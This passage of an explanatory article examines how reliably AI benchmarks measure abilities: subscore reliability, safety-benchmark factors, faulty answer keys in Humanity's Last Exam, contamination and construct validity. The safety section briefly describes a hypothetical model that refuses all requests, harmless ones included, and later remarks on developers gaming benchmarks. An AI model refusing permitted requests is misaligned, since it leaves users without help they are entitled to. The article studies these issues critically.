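For AI models, whether a profile adds information depends on which models an evaluator compares. If their true accuracies in a subject average about 70% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 20-item subscore has a reliability of about 0.79. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability falls to about 0.19. Short subscores are therefore worse at detecting separate strengths among leading models, even though those strengths matter more when choosing between them.

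### The subjects of *Humanity's Last Exam*

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, come close to applying this test to AI, though they don't use Haberman's statistic. They gave 428 text-only multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* to 29 models and examined whether the exam's eight subjects measure separate abilities.

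The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. In simulated data where every model had a single ability, they explained 3.1% on average, so the real figure was barely above chance. Further simulations showed that the method would usually have detected separate abilities if the correlation between them had been 0.8 or lower.

However, the ranking of models changes from subject to subject more than chance would explain. The median correlation between models' accuracies in two subjects was 0.43, while a single ability would have produced about 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the simulations that assumed a single ability gave a median as low as the observed one. One possible reason is that models have strengths that cut across the official subjects, such as recalling obscure facts or eliminating wrong options.

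Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities. That seems right, especially since engineering, physics and chemistry had only 18 to 26 questions each. The total score is also less precise for the two or three strongest models. The questions measured ability most precisely slightly below zero on the ability scale, and precision dropped sharply above zero, where those models were.

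### Safety benchmarks measure more than one thing

The best evidence against a single score comes from the study of eight safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. It covered 192 models and 5,255 questions, and 134 of the models had complete enough results for factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that contributed most to each:

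- Refusal strictness, which includes refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.
- Truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm, which had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The 47% is close to the half that Epoch AI found for capability benchmarks, but the two analyses support different conclusions. Epoch AI's second component barely stood out from chance, while a second safety factor explained another 22% of the variation. The methods differ, so this comparison is rough. The safety study also included both very small and very large models. Such a wide range should favour a general factor if the benchmarks measure things that improve together, but a more capable model isn't necessarily stricter.

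Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores by answering them. Scores on it had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that refused everything would get 100% on those two and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A model that responded correctly to two-thirds of the requests on each benchmark would have the same average but be much more useful.

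The need for more than one factor is clearer than the exact number. Two versions of a standard statistical check gave different results, one supporting two factors and the other three, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly decide between them. They also warn that the factor names summarise which benchmarks go together and are not necessarily validated concepts.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) found several dimensions within HarmBench alone. The study took the results of 81 AI models on 398 items and compared how well different statistical models predicted results held back from the fitting. The best statistical model with a single ability gave the held-back results a typical probability of 72%. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%.

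Much of the gain came from the copyright items. That makes sense, because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model has memorised it. Without those items, going from one ability to two raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. This improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data, so it is probably real, but such a small one is a weak reason to report two scores instead of one.

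A profile with a few well-chosen scores can require few questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three factors, 75 items in all, or less than 2% of the suite. On models left out of the fitting, the rankings from these tests correlated with those from the full data at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size did nearly as well for refusal strictness and contextual harm (0.90 and 0.87) but much worse for truthfulness (0.67). For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items, roughly 1% to 3% of the questions, were enough to recover the scores. These short tests reproduce the full benchmarks' results, including any faults in what the benchmarks measure.

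### Which decisions need more than the total

A total score is enough for tracking progress over several years, because old and new models differ much more in general ability than in their particular strengths. It is also enough for a rough ranking. A buyer considering thirty models can safely use an overall index to eliminate most of them, but might wrongly eliminate a specialist, since Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

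Choosing a model for a particular field requires results from that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. To limit noise, Epoch AI requires results from at least two benchmarks in the field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software and worse at mathematics than expected from their general index. The mathematics gap may be closing, as it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

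When a model has answered only a few questions in a field, it is better to combine its score there with its total score than to choose between them. Suppose a model's total score predicts 70% accuracy in law, and such predictions are typically off by 5 points. The model then gets 50% on a law test. Combining the two gives a best estimate of about 66% if the test had 20 questions, and about 56% if it had 200.

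More detailed profiles need the same scrutiny. Sinharay and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever reports diagnostic scores from a complex model. SkillEval hasn't clearly met that burden, because it predicted answers to familiar items less well than a one-ability model did.

Totals and subscores are averages over many answers, so they can't show whether to trust a particular one. They also don't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, which is why the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience did not have the highest net score. A user who knew only that model F in the calibration example was 70% accurate would trust its low-confidence answers too much and its high-confidence answers too little.

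## Faulty questions, leaked questions and what a test measures

Every method described so far takes the marks in the response matrix as given. But a mark can be wrong because the answer key is wrong, and a right answer is weaker evidence of ability if the model saw the question during training. Even if the marks are sound, the test may measure something other than the ability it is named after.

### What a wrong key does to a score

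Suppose a share e of a benchmark's keys are wrong. If a model answers sound questions correctly with probability p and matches a wrong key with probability m, its expected score is

score = (1 − e) × p + e × m

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a higher score is a warning sign. A model that scores 98%, for example, must have matched at least three in every five wrong keys. It may have learned the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, or it may have seen the keys.

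Wrong answer keys distort comparisons most when models are highly accurate. A model with a true accuracy of 96% makes four times as many mistakes as one with 99%. If 5% of the keys are wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong key, they score 91.2% and 94.1%, and the first appears to make only about one and a half times as many mistakes.

Some diagnostic measures suffer more than accuracy. The table shows the results for a model that knows every answer and always reports 100% confidence.

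| Measure | All keys right | 5% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 100 | 90 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hallucination rate | undefined | 100% |

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a flawless model will be marked wrong on those questions. The hallucination rate leaves out answers marked correct, so it counts only these and gives the model the worst possible rate. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because the model would fail the same 5% every time, as it would if it had fixed misconceptions. Low or negative item discrimination can help find some of the faulty questions, but someone still has to read them.

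### The audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it used one of its own agents and independent experts to check the 321 questions without images. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The literature supported about half, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

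One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

The way the exam's makers chose questions probably contributed to the errors. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, and they didn't require reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. If experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones, then the models fail 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% of submissions to 34% of accepted questions. This can happen in any benchmark that selects questions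 because models fail them, including Google's competition for *Humanity's First Exam*.

The makers responded with further reviews, which they describe in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from how each side counts. The makers also offered bounties for reporting errors and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep revising.

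They add that other expert-level benchmarks show similar disagreement and that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. That is fair, and a conflict with a published paper doesn't prove an answer wrong, since papers contain mistakes too. But reviewers were told to look for questions with a single, objectively correct answer. If specialists can't agree on the answer, it's hard to justify marking a model's response as simply right or wrong.

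### What changed when others repaired the exam

FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, attempted the whole exam. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, proceeded in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged.
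2. Two expert teams independently repaired flawed questions without changing what each was meant to test, and internal experts settled the final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 as uncertain.

The 1,143 questions include some where only the published explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect scores. The table therefore lists separately the questions whose wording or official answer changed. All figures are percentages, from the original exam to the revised one.

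| Model | Accuracy, whole exam | Accuracy, changed questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions were changed. Faulty questions also account for some of the models' measured overconfidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the whole exam fell from 45% to 36%.

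The gains may be somewhat overstated. Models helped identify suspect questions and propose repairs, so the new answer keys may favour the answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. In speculative decoding, for example, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. One repaired question was about the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because different computations on the chip produce slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory, but the original answer describes real hardware, so the question was arguably ambiguous rather than wrongly keyed.

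The 689 uncertain questions partly reflect the reviewers' limits. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could check the answers reliably. Among the questions that failed the first stage, they rated most problem statements in engineering and the humanities as uncertain and very few as definitely wrong.

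### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that statisticians recommend locking test data away, but machine-learning researchers made theirs freely available.

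According to *Measuring what Matters*, contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. A popular benchmark can also lose value without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, and their models become suited to that benchmark in particular.

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on 500 old questions and 78% on 500 new ones. The new questions may simply be harder, so the tester also needs to try both sets on a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared. If that model scores 70% on the old questions and 68% on the new ones, difficulty explains roughly 2 of the first model's 12-point drop. Contamination could explain the other 10 points, since chance alone would rarely make the two models' drops differ by more than about 7.

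For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, *Measuring what Matters* cites a study in which models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind, and concludes that contamination probably contributed to rising scores over time. Certification exams regularly provide new questions, so nobody has to write them for a benchmark. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese financial exams. People still had to check the results, because the software sometimes mistook a list of conditions for the answer options or copied "continued on the next page" into a question.

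Another check compares public questions with private ones from the same source. Kalai and colleagues note that *Humanity's Last Exam* has a private set for this purpose. On AA-Omniscience, the average gap between public and private questions was 0.2 points, an early but reassuring result. Private questions also need protection during testing, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers sends the questions there, even if the answers stay secret.

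The third sign is odd success, such as solving very hard questions while failing easier ones. Person-fit statistics can detect this pattern but can't distinguish a leak from luck or an unusual specialism. Matching a wrong answer in the key is better evidence, especially if nobody would reach that answer independently. A model that gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas might have reasoned its way there, but one that reproduces dozens of arbitrary errors has probably seen the key. The original accuracies of 8% to 20% on the changed questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* don't show that models had seen the key, because some of those questions had a correct answer all along and needed only new wording.

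### Does a memorised answer count?

In a test of facts, memorising the answer counts as knowing it. Nobody can work out the capital of Australia by reasoning, so a model that has memorised "Canberra" knows the fact in the same way as a person who learned it at school. But if the model gives the answer only when the question is worded exactly as in the test, it knows the fact only in the weakest of the four senses set out at the start.

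Contamination still spoils a test of facts, because the questions are a sample of a much larger field. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts in a field and then memorises the answers to all 500 test questions. It now knows those 500 facts and scores 100%, but the score doesn't show how many of the thousands of other facts it knows.

In a test of reasoning, a memorised answer is not evidence of the ability. Model B was one of the few models to answer correctly that five objects have 52 partitions. However, 52 is a Bell number, and the Bell numbers appear in many textbooks, so B may have remembered the answer without being able to count partitions. Asking B to list the partitions of four objects would be more informative. *Measuring what Matters* recommends addressing this problem in the definition of the ability, for instance by stating that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

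Most tests measure both recall and reasoning. A doctor, for example, needs to remember drug interactions and to reason about a patient who takes three of the drugs. In a benchmark of medical cases, memorised interactions can count as knowledge, while a memorised case can count as contamination.

### Defining the ability and testing only that

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no leaked questions can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. AIME, a mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

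*Measuring what Matters* (November 2025) is the largest review of this problem. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, a language model and human reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts then assessed them.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of the ability | 21.8% |
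| Used no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 84.0% |
| Presented no evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |
| Required a specific output format, which can itself cause errors | 21.1% |

Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested, such as those of harmlessness. These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely used ones.

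The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability precisely and measure its components separately.
- Control for other abilities that affect the score, such as following a format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Test for contamination and hold some questions back.
- Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
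- Analyse the errors to see whether they reflect the intended ability.
- Justify why the test is a valid measure of that ability.

The review applies the checklist to GSM8K. According to this assessment, the benchmark is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but claims about "logical reasoning" need more support because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Correlations between benchmarks provide some of that support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two traditional criteria. Benchmarks of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Epoch AI found correlations that were high within categories and nearly as high across them, which is good evidence of convergent validity but rather weak evidence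 of discriminant validity. Mathematics benchmarks, for example, measure something in common, but much of it isn't specific to mathematics.

### A ranking needs less evidence than a diagnosis

Benchmarks have been surprisingly useful given all these faults. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The article recalls how a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet set off the deep-learning revolution in 2012. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) also presents critics' arguments that competition encourages gaming, that researchers may build models that exploit quirks in the data, and that test scores give a distorted picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people.

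Hardt's defence rests largely on rankings. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024), a conference lecture, covers the external validity of rankings, meaning whether the order of models on one benchmark holds elsewhere. The formula for wrong keys shows why the order can survive faults that ruin the scores. If every model has the same chance m of matching a wrong key, the score always rises with p, so a better model still scores higher.

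Zhai and colleagues list results for seven models on the original and repaired versions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. All seven scored between 8 and 12 points higher on the repaired version, but their order stayed the same, except that two models that had tied were now 0.6 points apart.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* examines whether a faulty benchmark can still establish the order of the models, the level of their scores or the ability it is supposed to measure. A ranking only has to put the models in the right order, but contamination could distort even that if one developer's training data contained the questions and another's didn't.

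A diagnosis usually depends on score levels and specific abilities, so it can wrongly describe a model as overconfident or weak in physics even if the model's rank is right. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The corrections raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, so a subject profile based on the original exam would have made the models look weaker in those fields than they were.

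Anyone who reports a specific weakness should therefore check the questions behind it. This is often manageable, since a diagnosis may rest on only 20 or 30 failures. But checking the failures alone can only raise the score, because every correction changes an answer's mark from wrong to right. A fair check also covers a sample of the answers marked right, where a model may have matched a faulty answer key or remembered a leaked answer.
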